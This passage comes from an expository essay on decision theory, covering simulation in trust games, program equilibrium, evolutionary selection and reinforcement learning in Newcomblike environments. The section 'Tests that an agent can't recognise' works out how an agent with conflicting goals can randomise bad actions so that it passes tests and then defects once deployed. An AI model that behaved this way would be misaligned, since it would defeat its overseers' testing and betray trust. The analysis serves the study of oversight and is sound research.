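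Partial trust is worth 10q − 25(1 − q), or 35q − 25, to Alice. This equals the value of full trust, 120q − 100, when q is 75/85, or about 88.2 percent. (The paper gives 88.3 percent, next to a fraction with the wrong denominator.) If Bob sends a less cooperative robot than that and Alice simulates it, she switches to partial trust, which is worse for him. At 88.2 percent, either level of trust earns Alice about $5,900 on average, enough to cover the fee.

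She still won't simulate every time, since she would save $2,000 by skipping it whenever she was sure of finding the 88.2 percent robot. In equilibrium, Bob sends that robot 92 percent of the time and one that always defects 8 percent of the time. Alice simulates about 31 percent of the time, and then either trusts fully or walks out. Otherwise she trusts partially without looking. These figures come from putting the payoffs into the paper's general formulas, and they give the following averages in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

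| What a simulation reveals | Without partial trust | With partial trust |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation available | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The robot's probabilities | 0, 0 | 3.4, 17.2 |
| The robot's action | 17.6, 20 | 17.6, 20 |

Alice makes a profit in this mixture-only equilibrium if the simulation costs less than about $4,760.

Partial trust helps only if its ratio of possible gain to possible loss is better than that of full trast. Here the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. If partial trust instead meant lending half the money, for a gain of 10 or a loss of 50, the ratios would be equal and Bob could again push Alice's profit down to zero. Partial trust would then add nothing, because Alice could already get the same averages by flipping a coin between trusting fully and walking out. If the possible loss were 60, partial trust would be strictly dominated by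 trusting fully with probability 0.55 and otherwise walking out, which gains 11 or loses 55 on average.

### When it helps to know the mixture

Kovařík and colleagues prove that these results hold more generally. With partial trust, mixture simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if the gain-to-loss condition holds, simulating lowers Alice's payoff by a small enough amount, and full cooperation is valuable enough to Bob. It cannot do so if the robot sees Alice's move before acting and never picks a response when another would be better for both players. For example, a robot that recognised partial trust could always defect against it and cooperate 83.3 percent of the time under full trust, which would again leave Alice with nothing to gain from simulating.

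Mixture simulation can also help players who have to coordinate. In another example, Alice and Bob choose between two ventures and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Each venture is a trust game in which Bob loses 99 if Alice walks out. Walking out earns Alice 10 in the first venture and 9 in the second, so Bob's robot has to be slightly more reliable in the first. Alice prefers the first venture and Bob prefers the second. Either of them can also refuse to take part, for a payoff of 1, and without simulation both refuse.

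With a simulation fee of 1, there is an equilibrium in which Bob's robot enters Alice's favourite venture eight times out of nine and Bob's favourite otherwise. Because Bob picks the venture before sending the robot, Alice can learn which one to enter even from a simulation that reveals only probabilities. She averages about 8.9 and he averages about 21.7. To keep Bob willing to enter both ventures, she has to simulate 129 times out of 130. (In the paper's proof she simulates about half the time, but then Bob would never choose his own favourite.) Kovařík and colleagues warn that the arrangement is fragile. If Bob switched to his own favourite a little too often, Alice would always simulate, so he would always enter his favourite. She would then know where he was going and stop simulating, and the arrangement would collapse.

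Learning less can even be better for both players. Suppose Bob has to put his profits into an account protected by a randomly chosen password. If Alice's simulation reveals his exact actions, it also reveals the password, and she can steal the money. Bob therefore refuses to deal with her almost every time. If the simulation reveals only probabilities, Alice learns just that the password is random. In the paper's version, a correct guess earns her slightly more than the amount in the account, and a wrong guess costs her twice what a correct one earns. With three equally likely passwords, she loses on average by guessing, so the partial-trust deal can go ahead.

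Neither kind of simulation is always better. Bob's private randomiser lets him take too much of the profit in the trust game, but it also keeps the password safe. There is probably no simple rule for deciding in advance, because Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to determine whether mixture simulation would create an equilibrium that is better for both players. No known method can answer that question quickly for every large game.

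Making mixture simulation available never removes an existing equilibrium. If Bob always sends the same robot, Alice already knows its probabilities in equilibrium and has no reason to pay to learn them. The outcome where she walks out therefore remains an equilibrium in the partial-trust game, and the theory does not guarantee that the players will reach the better one.

### Tests that an agent can't recognise

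Kovařík and colleagues assume that Alice learns the robot's probabilities exactly. If she could only estimate them by watching the robot run, she would struggle to tell an 83.3 percent robot from an 88.2 percent one. Even after 200 runs, the standard error of her estimate would be about 2.5 percentage points, or half the difference between them.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) analyses problems where the simulator has to rely on test runs. The agent can take an action that the simulator considers good or one it considers bad. The simulator deploys the agent only if it takes the good action in every test. The agent can't distinguish a test from deployment, and doesn't remember earlier tests. In one example, an agent whose goals conflict with the simulator's gets a payoff of 10 for the bad action in deployment and 1 for the good one. If it takes the bad action in a test, it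 gets 0.

An agent that knew it had been deployed would always take the bad action. An agent that doesn't know may do best by randomising. If it takes the bad action with probability b, drawn afresh each time, it passes n tests with probability (1 − b)ⁿ and then averages 1 + 9b. The best value of b depends on the number of tests (original arithmetic from those payoffs):

| Number of tests | Best b | Chance that it is deployed and takes the bad action | Average payoff |
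|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 25% | 2.78 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 14% | 1.83 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 5% | 1.13 |
| 9 or more | 0 | 0% | 1 |

The agent needs fresh randomness for this. If it reused the same seed, any draw that made it take the bad action in deployment would also have made it fail the first test.

The mixture is stable in the same way as the one Neal found for a player with three simulations. With one test and b = 4/9, the agent reaches deployment five times for every nine times it faces the test. The bad action gains 9 in deployment and loses 5 in the test. A CDT agent that weights the two situations by how often they arise is therefore indifferent between the actions.

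Economists distinguish between "screening" agents (catching the ones that behave badly) and "disciplining" them (giving them a reason to behave well). Kovařík and colleagues credit the distinction to Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen. In this example, a single test screens out the agent 44 percent of the time. Nine tests discipline it completely, but because it then passes them all, the simulator can't tell it from an agent with good intentions. It would still take the bad action if it learned to recognise deployment.

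### Programs that read each other

In all these games, only one side inspects the other. But two computer programs can inspect each other, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of open questions for economists, notes that this lets AI agents commit and coordinate in ways that people cannot. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the basic idea to a 1988 paper by Howard and credits Tennenholtz with formalising it in 2004. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

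In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both players can submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program. Each then gets 3. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects and the player who changed gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change programs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a CDT agent defects even if its opponent resembles it. But if the players submit programs that can read each other's code, a CDT agent can endorse a copy-checking program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because the program it submits causes the other program's response. "Always defect" is not a dominant program, even though defecting is still the dominant action. Against the copy-checking program, "always defect" gets a payoff of 1, while a second copy-checking program gets 3.

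Tennenholtz proved that programs that read each other can sustain any average payoffs that are possible in the game and give each player at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out. Letting programs read each other therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Cooperation can also be bad for outsiders, as when two sellers' programs keep prices high.

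The copy-checking program is brittle. If one player adds a space or a comment to the code, both programs defect, even though both players wanted to cooperate. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", is one remedy. It looks for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two DupocBots cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, and this is again an equilibrium. However, searching for proofs about another program can take an impractical amount of computing.

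Inspection can also be unreliable. Kovařík and colleagues mention Halpern and Pass's model of "translucent players", who provisionally settle on a strategy and know that the other player may notice if they change it. Suppose that two players have settled on cooperating, and that if one switches to defection, the other notices with probability v and defects too. Cooperating is then at least as good as switching when v is 1/2 or more. The threshold was the same for a partly similar player who copied the switch with probability v.

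### Programs that run each other

A program could also run the other program and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each run starts another, and neither program ever produces an answer. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result.

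When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates immediately. Each earlier program in the chain copies the answer of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 20 runs on average. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates 5 percent of the time, so the defector gets an average of 1.2 instead of the 3 it could have gotten by cooperating.

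How small ε has to be depends on whether the opponent can randomise. An ε of up to 1/2 deters a program that always defects, but ε has to be at most 1/3 to deter one that defects only occasionally. (This calculation is original.) These limits match those for the partly similar players that Kundu and colleagues study, with 1 − ε in place of the degree of similarity, because Oesterheld's program also copies the opponent's probabilities rather than the action it draws.

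In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how much programs of this kind can achieve. Unlike programs that check for copies, simulation-based programs treat any two programs that act the same in the same way, so a stray comment makes no difference. Cooper and colleagues also consider them more practical than programs that search for proofs. They show that if the programs share a source of randomness, simulation can sustain all the results in Tennenholtz's theorem. Without it, simulation can still sustain many more than Oesterheld's original program, but not all of them.

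In the game where defecting against a cooperator pays 8, a public random signal that assigned one copy to defect and the other to cooperate raised their average to 4, but the copy assigned to cooperate could gain a point by defecting. Two players can avoid this problem by submitting programs that they cannot change once the signal arrives. Each program follows the signal if the other is an exact copy and otherwise defects, so a player who submits a different program averages at most 1.

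## Dominated strategies in evolving populations

A strategy can spread through a population even if nobody chooses it. In a population game, each member of a large population follows a fixed strategy, meets other members, and receives a payoff. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, because their users have more offspring or because other members copy them. Skyrms (2007) points out that this process can describe cultural evolution or social learning as well as genetic evolution.

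In the replicator dynamic, the best-known model, a strategy's share of the population grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

### Random matching

Suppose random pairs play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. If a share x of the population cooperates, defectors average 1 + x points more than cooperators. The ratio of cooperators to defectors therefore shrinks at a rate of 1 + x, which is never less than 1. A population that starts with 99 cooperators for every defector has fewer than one cooperator for every 200 defectors by time 10, and its average payoff falls from almost 3 to almost 1. The same argument works for any strategy that another one strictly dominates, if both are present at the start.

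The replicator dynamic also eliminates strategies that only a mixture dominates. In the guessing game, a correct guess pays $4, a wrong one pays nothing, and passing pays $1. Suppose some guests in a population always guess left, some always guess right, and some always pass. *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2011) gives a short proof that covers this case. The proof uses the geometric mean of the two guessing groups' shares, divided by the share of guests who pass. The logarithm of this ratio grows at the average payoff of the two guesses minus the payoff from passing, which is 2 − 1 = 1 wherever the hosts hide their coins. Since the geometric mean can't exceed 1/2, the share of guests who pass shrinks to zero.

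Nobody in this population randomizes, so the mixture that dominates passing exists only as an average over two groups. The hosts can respond to the groups' sizes, but not to the individual guest. If each host could predict the guest's guess, guessers would win nothing and passing would take over the population.

The proof also needs growth to be proportional to payoffs. Suppose instead that a guest's first dollar adds 1 to their strategy's growth rate and each further dollar adds only 0.1. Passing then grows at 1 and a correct guess at 1.3. If all the hosts use the left hand half the time and the right hand the other half, each guessing group grows at an average of 0.65, and passing takes over. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, found the general condition, which they call convex monotonicity. Whenever a mixture earns more than a pure strategy,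 the average growth rate of the mixture's actions must also be higher than the pure strategy's. They show that this is sufficient, and essentially necessary, for eliminating every strictly dominated pure strategy.

### Dominated strategies that survive

Many reasonable dynamics do not eliminate even a strategy that a single other strategy dominates. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, consider every dynamic that meets four conditions:

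- small changes in payoffs or in the population cause only small changes in its direction of movement
- strategies' growth rates correlate positively with their payoffs whenever the population is moving
- the population stops moving only at a Nash equilibrium
- away from equilibrium, some agents discover an unused strategy if it is a best response

For any such dynamic, they prove that there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points.

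The construction is easiest to follow in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −2. Under several common dynamics, the population cycles endlessly among the three moves. Hofbauer and Sandholm add a fourth strategy, a "twin" of scissors with identical payoffs, and show that scissors and its twin end up with equal shares of the population. They then reduce the twin's payoff by a small amount d in every encounter. Scissors now strictly dominates the twin, but a small enough d changes the cycle only slightly, so the twin keeps a substantial share. For the general theorem, they replace rock-paper-scissors with a specially designed game, because some dynamics that meet the theorem's conditions might settle down in rock-paper-scissors.

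The twin survives because agents don't compare it with scissors often enough, and respond too weakly when they do. When paper is doing badly, agents who play it gain by switching to either scissors or the twin, and they choose whichever they happen to consider. An agent who plays the twin can gain only d by moving to scissors, so agents make that switch slowly, and meanwhile the cycle brings more agents to the twin.

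The twin can persist even when its disadvantage, d, is not tiny. In one dynamic, agents consider a strategy at random and switch at a rate proportional to what they would gain. The twin's share keeps returning to at least 10 percent for d up to 0.31, and to at least 1 percent for d up to 0.66. If agents instead compare the new strategy with the population's average payoff, the limits on d are 0.14 and 0.22.

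Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio of twins to scissors shrinks at rate d, so the twin disappears. But this result is fragile. In one of Hofbauer and Sandholm's simulations, the twin survived under a dynamic that was nine-tenths imitation and one-tenth direct search. According to *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Imitation Dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022), the twin can also survive under imitation alone if the way agents pick whom to imitate favours rare or common strategies. For example, an agent might meet three others, list the strategies they use, and consider one from the list at random. If two play scissors and one plays the twin, the agent considers the twin with probability one half instead of one third.

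These results weaken the claim that evolution or experience will produce agents who avoid dominated strategies. They don't give anyone a reason to play the twin, since everyone who plays it would earn more by playing scissors. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that an agent who notices that a strategy is dominated should drop it, but doubt that agents in large, complicated games always notice. Dominated strategies also survive only while payoffs keep changing. If the population settles under one of their dynamics, it settles at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody plays a strictly dominated strategy.

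### Meeting one's own type

With correlated matching, a dominated action can spread because it pays better on average. In a donation game, each player can pay 1 to give the other 3:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting is better by 1 in both columns. Suppose that a player is paired with their own type with probability r and otherwise with a random member of the population. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector's partner does so with probability (1 − r)x. Then:

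- cooperators average 3[r + (1 − r)x] − 1
- defectors average 3(1 − r)x

The difference is 3r − 1 for every x, so cooperation spreads when r is greater than 1/3. (Because some random partners also share the player's type, r = 1/3 means that two-thirds of partners do when the population is evenly split.)

Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, derives the general rule. Let R be the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the probability that a defector's partner does. Cooperation spreads when R times the benefit exceeds the cost. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule, after W. D. Hamilton, who used it to explain altruism between relatives.

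The calculation has the same form as EDT. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), Skyrms argued that Richard Jeffrey's theory of decision, the original version of EDT, is the correct framework for evolution with correlated encounters. When pairing is random, the same probabilities apply to every strategy, as they do to every act in a CDT calculation. When pairing is correlated, the probabilities have to be conditional on the strategy. An EDT agent who used these conditional probabilities would cooperate in the donation game when r is above 1/3, while a CDT agent would always defect.

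Correlated matching is consistent with the theorem about dominated strategies, which concerns each strategy's average payoff in every possible state of the population. When r is above 1/3, cooperators have the higher average payoff in every state, so defection is strictly dominated in the population game, and the replicator dynamic eliminates it.

### What spreads and what to choose

A defender of CDT can accept all this and still defect. Suppose that r is 1/2 and the population is evenly split. Cooperators average 1.25 and defectors 0.75, but a cooperator who defected once would expect 2.25 from that encounter. Siblings may tend to share a type because they share genes, but one sibling's decision to defect doesn't change the other's genes. Selection describes which types spread, whereas an individual deciding what to do already has a type and a partner.

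This objection seems right as far as it goes. In Skyrms's words, "the real players are the strategies", which persist while individuals come and go. A comparison between strategies depends partly on which strategies each one meets, and an individual may be unable to change which ones it meets. In Neal's similar case of two groups of Prisoner's Dilemma players, cooperators were richer overall, although defectors did better within each group.

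But the objection doesn't show that an individual should defect either. CDT and EDT still disagree about what to do when the partner is an exact copy, and counting offspring can't settle that disagreement. Reproductive success also isn't the same as success by an individual's own standards, and Skyrms adds in his 2007 lecture that the social arrangements that have evolved are not all admirable.

### Individuals who randomise and populations that split

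Half of a population may play one action while half plays another, or every member may flip a coin between them. Biologists use the game of Hawk–Dove to compare these cases. Two animals compete for something worth 2. Two hawks fight, and the loser suffers an injury that costs 4. A hawk takes everything from a dove, and two doves share:

| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
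| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Neither action dominates the other. With random matching and a share h of hawks, hawks average 2 − 3h and doves average 1 − h. These are equal when h is 1/2, and everyone then averages 0.5. Doves do better when h is above 1/2, and hawks do better when it is below.

A population in which every animal plays hawk with probability 1/2 has the same mix of encounters and average payoff as the split population. With random matching in a large population, an observer who saw only single encounters couldn't tell the two apart. Playing hawk with probability 1/2 is also an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that if nearly everyone plays it, selection removes any rare alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* credits John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 paper *The Logic of Animal Conflict* with bringing the concept into wide use.

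The two populations stop being equivalent if animals tend to meet their own type. Let r be the probability of an assorted pairing, as in the donation game. The formulas behind this table are original derivations, (1 − 3r)/(2(1 − r)) for the split population up to r = 1/3 and (1 − r)/(2(1 + r)) for the randomisers:

| r | Share of hawks in a split population | Probability that each randomiser plays hawk |
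|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A pure hawk always fights when it meets its own type, but an animal that plays hawk 10 percent of the time does so in only 1 percent of such meetings, because the two animals draw independently. At r = 0.4, a rare pure hawk among doves would average 0.8, less than the doves' 1, but a rare 10 percent hawk would average about 1.05. Selection can therefore favour a randomiser even when it would eliminate both pure hawks and any split between hawks and doves. If paired relatives always drew the same action, randomisers would play hawk with a probability equal to the share of hawks in a split population.

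The same distinction resolves part of a puzzle Skyrms discusses. Hamilton suggested modeling games between relatives by adding to each player's payoff the partner's payoff multiplied by their relatedness. In one dilemma, two defectors get 2 each, two cooperators get 3 each, and a lone defector gets 7 while the lone cooperator gets 1. Between clones, Hamilton's method turns these payoffs into 4 each for mutual defection, 6 each for mutual cooperation, and 8 each when the players make different moves. This suggests that evolution will produce a mixture. Skyrms objects that clones always meet their own type, so cooperators get 3, defectors get 2, and cooperation should win.

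Skyrms is right about pure types. But clones who each cooperate independently with probability 2/3 would have an average payoff of about 3.33, the highest they can achieve. Hamilton's revised payoffs for the two actions are also equal at this mixture. (This calculation is original.) Hamilton's method therefore gives the right answer for clones only if they can randomise.

Randomising can also matter with no assortment at all, if everyone faces the same luck in each generation. Viossat cites a result by Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer (1992) that the replicator dynamic with separate generations may fail to eliminate a strategy that only a mixture dominates. Suppose that each guest in the guessing game leaves 0.25 descendants plus one for every dollar earned, and that all the hosts use the left hand in one generation and the right hand in the next. Over two generations, the groups multiply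 by these factors (original arithmetic):

| Guests | First generation | Second generation | Both generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess left | 4.25 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| Always guess right | 0.25 | 4.25 | 1.06 |
| Always pass | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Each flips a coin | 2.25 | 2.25 | 5.06 |

Passing outgrows both pure guesses, even though an even mixture of the two dominates it, because a group whose members all make the same guess is almost wiped out by one generation in which that guess is wrong. A group whose members each flip their own coin avoids this, since half of them guess correctly in every generation. Here a dominated strategy disappears only if some individuals play the mixture that dominates it.

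### Types that others can see

Cooperators can also find each other by recognition. The economist Arthur Robson called this a "secret handshake" in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990). Suppose everyone in a population defects, and a few mutants appear who display a new signal. They cooperate with anyone who displays it and defect against everyone else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the mutants get 1 against the old defectors, just as the defectors do, but 3 against each other, so they spread even if very rare.

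The success is temporary because a later mutant can display the signal and defect. This mutant gets a payoff of 5 from everyone who trusts the signal, so it spreads and the population returns to defection. The improvement can last in a game where players only need to coordinate on the better of two equilibria, because an impostor would gain nothing.

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) assumed that imposture is impossible. In their model, an agent's preferences determine its behaviour, while material payoffs determine how fast its type spreads. If opponents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give both players more if both used it. Agents then play superrationally, cooperating for certain in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and with probability 3/4 when a lone defector gets 8. If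 opponents can't see preferences and matching is random, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, which in either version is mutual defection. Even a slight chance of seeing an opponent's preferences can make an inefficient equilibrium unstable.

In *Homo Moralis*, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) found that when preferences are hidden and matching is assortative, selection favours agents who give weight 1 − r to their own payoff against what the other player actually does, and weight r to the payoff they would get if the other player did the same as they do. In the donation game, cooperating lowers the first payoff by 1 and raises the second by 2, so these agents cooperate when 3r − 1 is positive, which again gives a threshold of 1/3. When everybody has these preferences, they have the same equilibria as the partly similar players that Kundu and colleagues describe.

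Alger and Weibull's agents aren't playing a strategy that is dominated under their own preferences when they cooperate. A CDT agent with these preferences would cooperate too, without treating its choice as evidence of anything. Selection for cooperative behaviour therefore doesn't necessarily favour EDT or FDT, because it can change what agents want without changing how they reason.

### Functional decision theory under selection

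*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates competition between decision theories. In the main experiment, 10,000 agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1. A third of them always cooperate, a third always defect and stand in for CDT agents, and a third follow FDT. Before each game, an agent sees a signal of its opponent's type, which is correct with probability 0.9. The model assumes that two FDT agents who see the same signal always act alike.

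With these numbers, an FDT agent cooperates when the signal indicates another FDT agent and otherwise defects. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8, CDT agents 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1. After every generation of 100 games, the simulation replaces 1 percent of the population, favouring agents with high scores, and gives another 0.1 percent a random type. FDT agents come to dominate the population.

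FDT agents eventually won when the signal's accuracy was about 0.65 or higher. At 0.6 or lower, they always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. They also won from a small initial share, but only when agents sometimes changed type at random. Topper reports that FDT agents started cooperating with each other when they were about as numerous as the CDT agents. But the paper's formula implies that they should start much earlier, at about 6.5 percent of a population in which everyone else defects.

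The simulation shows that recognising cooperators and cooperating only with them can pay. It gives little support to FDT in particular, because a simple type that cooperated whenever it saw the FDT signal, without any reasoning, would have earned exactly as much. Topper left out EDT agents, who could have used the same correlation. The model also has no impostors. Suppose that nearly everyone follows FDT, and a mutant gives off FDT's signals but always defects. It would average 9.4, while the FDT agents average 6.7, so it would spread just as Robson's impostors do. (This calculation is original.)

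Topper also acknowledges the oddity that agents still defect if they see the wrong signal, even when the whole population follows FDT and everyone knows it. They ought to realise that the signal is mistaken and that they would all do better to ignore it.

In a second experiment, agents try to guess two-thirds of the average guess in their population. When the population starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and random guessers, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average, and CDT agents guess 23.68. The populations settle at about 78 percent FDT and 22 percent CDT. But Topper's CDT agents ignore each other when they estimate the average, and CDT doesn't require this, since an agent can predict guesses that it doesn't influence.

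Topper also tests a Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One always holds 1,000. The other holds 10,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box when it sees both full, and is empty otherwise. The predictor is right 99 percent of the time. FDT agents leave the 1,000 when they see both boxes full and average 9,910, while CDT agents take everything they see and average 1,100. FDT took over within 100 generations. When Topper chose the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT dominated in three of six runs.

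An agent who sees two full boxes gives up a certain 1,000 by taking only one, so the simulation shows selection favouring agents who would choose a dominated action. But defenders of CDT already accept that it is better to be such an agent before the prediction, and the average incomes of the two types are irrelevant to what an agent should do after seeing that both boxes are full.

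## Reinforcement learners whose environment responds to their policy

In reinforcement learning, a program improves through trial and error. It tries actions, records the rewards, and gradually favours the actions that have led to the highest rewards. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. The standard theory assumes that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the action taken.

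Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study environments that respond to an agent's policy, including the probabilities it assigns to actions, as well as to its actions. They call such an environment a Newcomblike decision process. Suppose that, in an experiment, a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day, and other drivers can't tell which. Careful days have slower journeys but fewer accidents, so the results favour careful driving. Once careful self-driving cars are common, however, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, cut in front of them and don't give way. Journeys then take much longer than on careful days in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

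### How a learner comes to take both boxes

A value-based learner keeps an estimate of each action's value in each state. In a problem with one state, each time it takes an action, it moves that action's estimate towards the reward by a fraction of the difference, called the learning rate. If the estimate is 8, the reward is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 8.2. The learner favours the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries others in case they are better.

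In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor follows the matching-odds rule, so if the policy takes only the opaque box with probability q, she puts the 10 in it with probability q.

| q | Average from one box | Average from both boxes | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
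| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A learner that starts with q at 0.9 finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so it lowers q. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, and the learner's payoff estimates for both choices fall, but they still differ by 5. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5, although always taking one would earn 10. Similarly, a self-driving car can learn to drive carefully because careful driving is better however other drivers treat it, even if they would treat a bolder car better.

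The learner has no model of causation, but it learns to choose as CDT would. It estimates the values of both actions from experience under the same policy, so the opaque box is equally likely to be full in both estimates.

The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If she predicts each action with 90 percent accuracy, however the learner randomises, taking one box earns an average of 9 and taking both earns an average of 6. The learner then faces an ordinary learning problem and takes one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an early experiment in which basic learners faced versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma and learned the action with the highest expected utility. Bell and colleagues think a predictor who knows only the probability of each action is more realistic for AI, since a program can at least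 act pseudo-randomly, while someone with its source code may be able to work out its probabilities.

### Where learning can settle

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the final policy is ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting, meaning that every action the policy uses there is optimal given that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner eventually chooses only actions with the highest or nearly highest estimated values, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges.

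Once the policy settles, so does the environment, and the estimates approach the true values. The learner would then drop any inferior action it was using, and exploration would reveal any better action it was not using. Several standard learning methods meet the accuracy condition if they try every action infinitely often, their learning rates are suitable, and the environment is continuous, meaning that a small change in policy changes rewards and transitions only slightly.

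A learner that stops exploring only needs the actions it still uses to be equally good, which is a weaker requirement. Every pure policy meets it, including one-boxing, because a pure policy uses only one action. A learner that never tries taking both boxes can keep earning 10 because it never discovers the extra 5.

The best policy can fail even the weaker requirement. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, the first action always earns 1 more than the second, but both rewards fall steeply as the policy moves away from an even mixture. The second action is therefore strictly dominated, yet the best policy plays it with probability 0.495 and earns about 0.50 on average. A learner that keeps exploring can settle only on the first action, which then earns −24.

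By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment is continuous, but one may not exist if it is discontinuous. Suppose that Death goes to Damascus if the traveller's probability of staying there is at least 1/2, and otherwise goes to Aleppo. (This example is original.) If the probability is at least 1/2, the only optimal policy is to leave for certain, and if it is lower, the only optimal policy is to stay for certain, so no policy is ratifiable.

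If the other player in a symmetric game follows the same policy as the learner, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. A value-based learner that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own policy can therefore converge only to defection.

### A ratifiable mixture

Bell and colleagues also describe a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5. Meeting him in Damascus pays 0 and avoiding him pays 10. Death knows the traveller's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. If x is the traveller's probability of going to Aleppo, then:

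- going to Aleppo is worth 5x + 10(1 − x), or 10 − 5x
- staying in Damascus is worth 10x

These are equal when x is 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, averaging 6.67, compared with 5 for always going to Aleppo and 0 for always staying.

Whether a learner finds this mixture depends on how it explores. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated payoff, but tries another with a small probability e. It cannot converge to the mixture, because its policy always strongly favours one action. In the original Death in Damascus, where meeting Death pays 0 in either city, it averages 20e(1 − e). That is 1.8 when e is 0.1 and approaches 0 as e shrinks, while an even mixture averages 5. Switching between cities doesn't help, even if the learner visits each equally often in the long run, because Death knows which city its current policy favours.

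A "softmax" learner can hold a mixture because it gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with the action's estimated value. A temperature parameter, which the learner lowers over time, controls how strongly it favours the action with the higher estimate. Bell and colleagues simulated the Aleppo problem for 5,000 rounds per run and found that softmax learners reliably reached the 2/3 mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough. The success rate changed abruptly when the temperature fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds played. Random errors in an average shrink at the same rate, so faster cooling plausibly makes the learner commit to a city because of a chance error.

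### Learners that never settle

Learning may not reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. Bell and colleagues prove this with the "Repellor Problem", which has three actions arranged in a cycle. Each action's reward includes the probability of the next action in the cycle. When all three probabilities are above 1/4, there is also a bonus, which is larger for actions the policy plays more often.

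The only ratifiable policy is the even mixture. But if one action becomes slightly more likely than the others, the bonus makes it more rewarding, and the learner moves further from the mixture. By the theorem, the policy almost surely never converges if the learner explores forever, uses the same learning rate for all actions, and responds ever more sharply to differences in its estimates, as a softmax learner does when its temperature falls to zero. This failure greatly reduces the learner's reward. By an original calculation from the paper's formula, the even mixture has an average reward of about 2.03, while any policy that gives some action a probability of 1/4 or less averages at most 1/3.

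Bell and colleagues suspect that a much simpler game has the same effect. The learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses moves with the same probabilities as the learner, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In their simulations, softmax learners kept changing their policies, and epsilon-greedy learners favoured each move for longer and longer periods. They have not proved that this continues forever. Even if a learner converged, it would score poorly, because the only ratifiable policy is the even mixture, which averages −3. Always playing rock would draw every round and score 0.

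### Learning about whole policies

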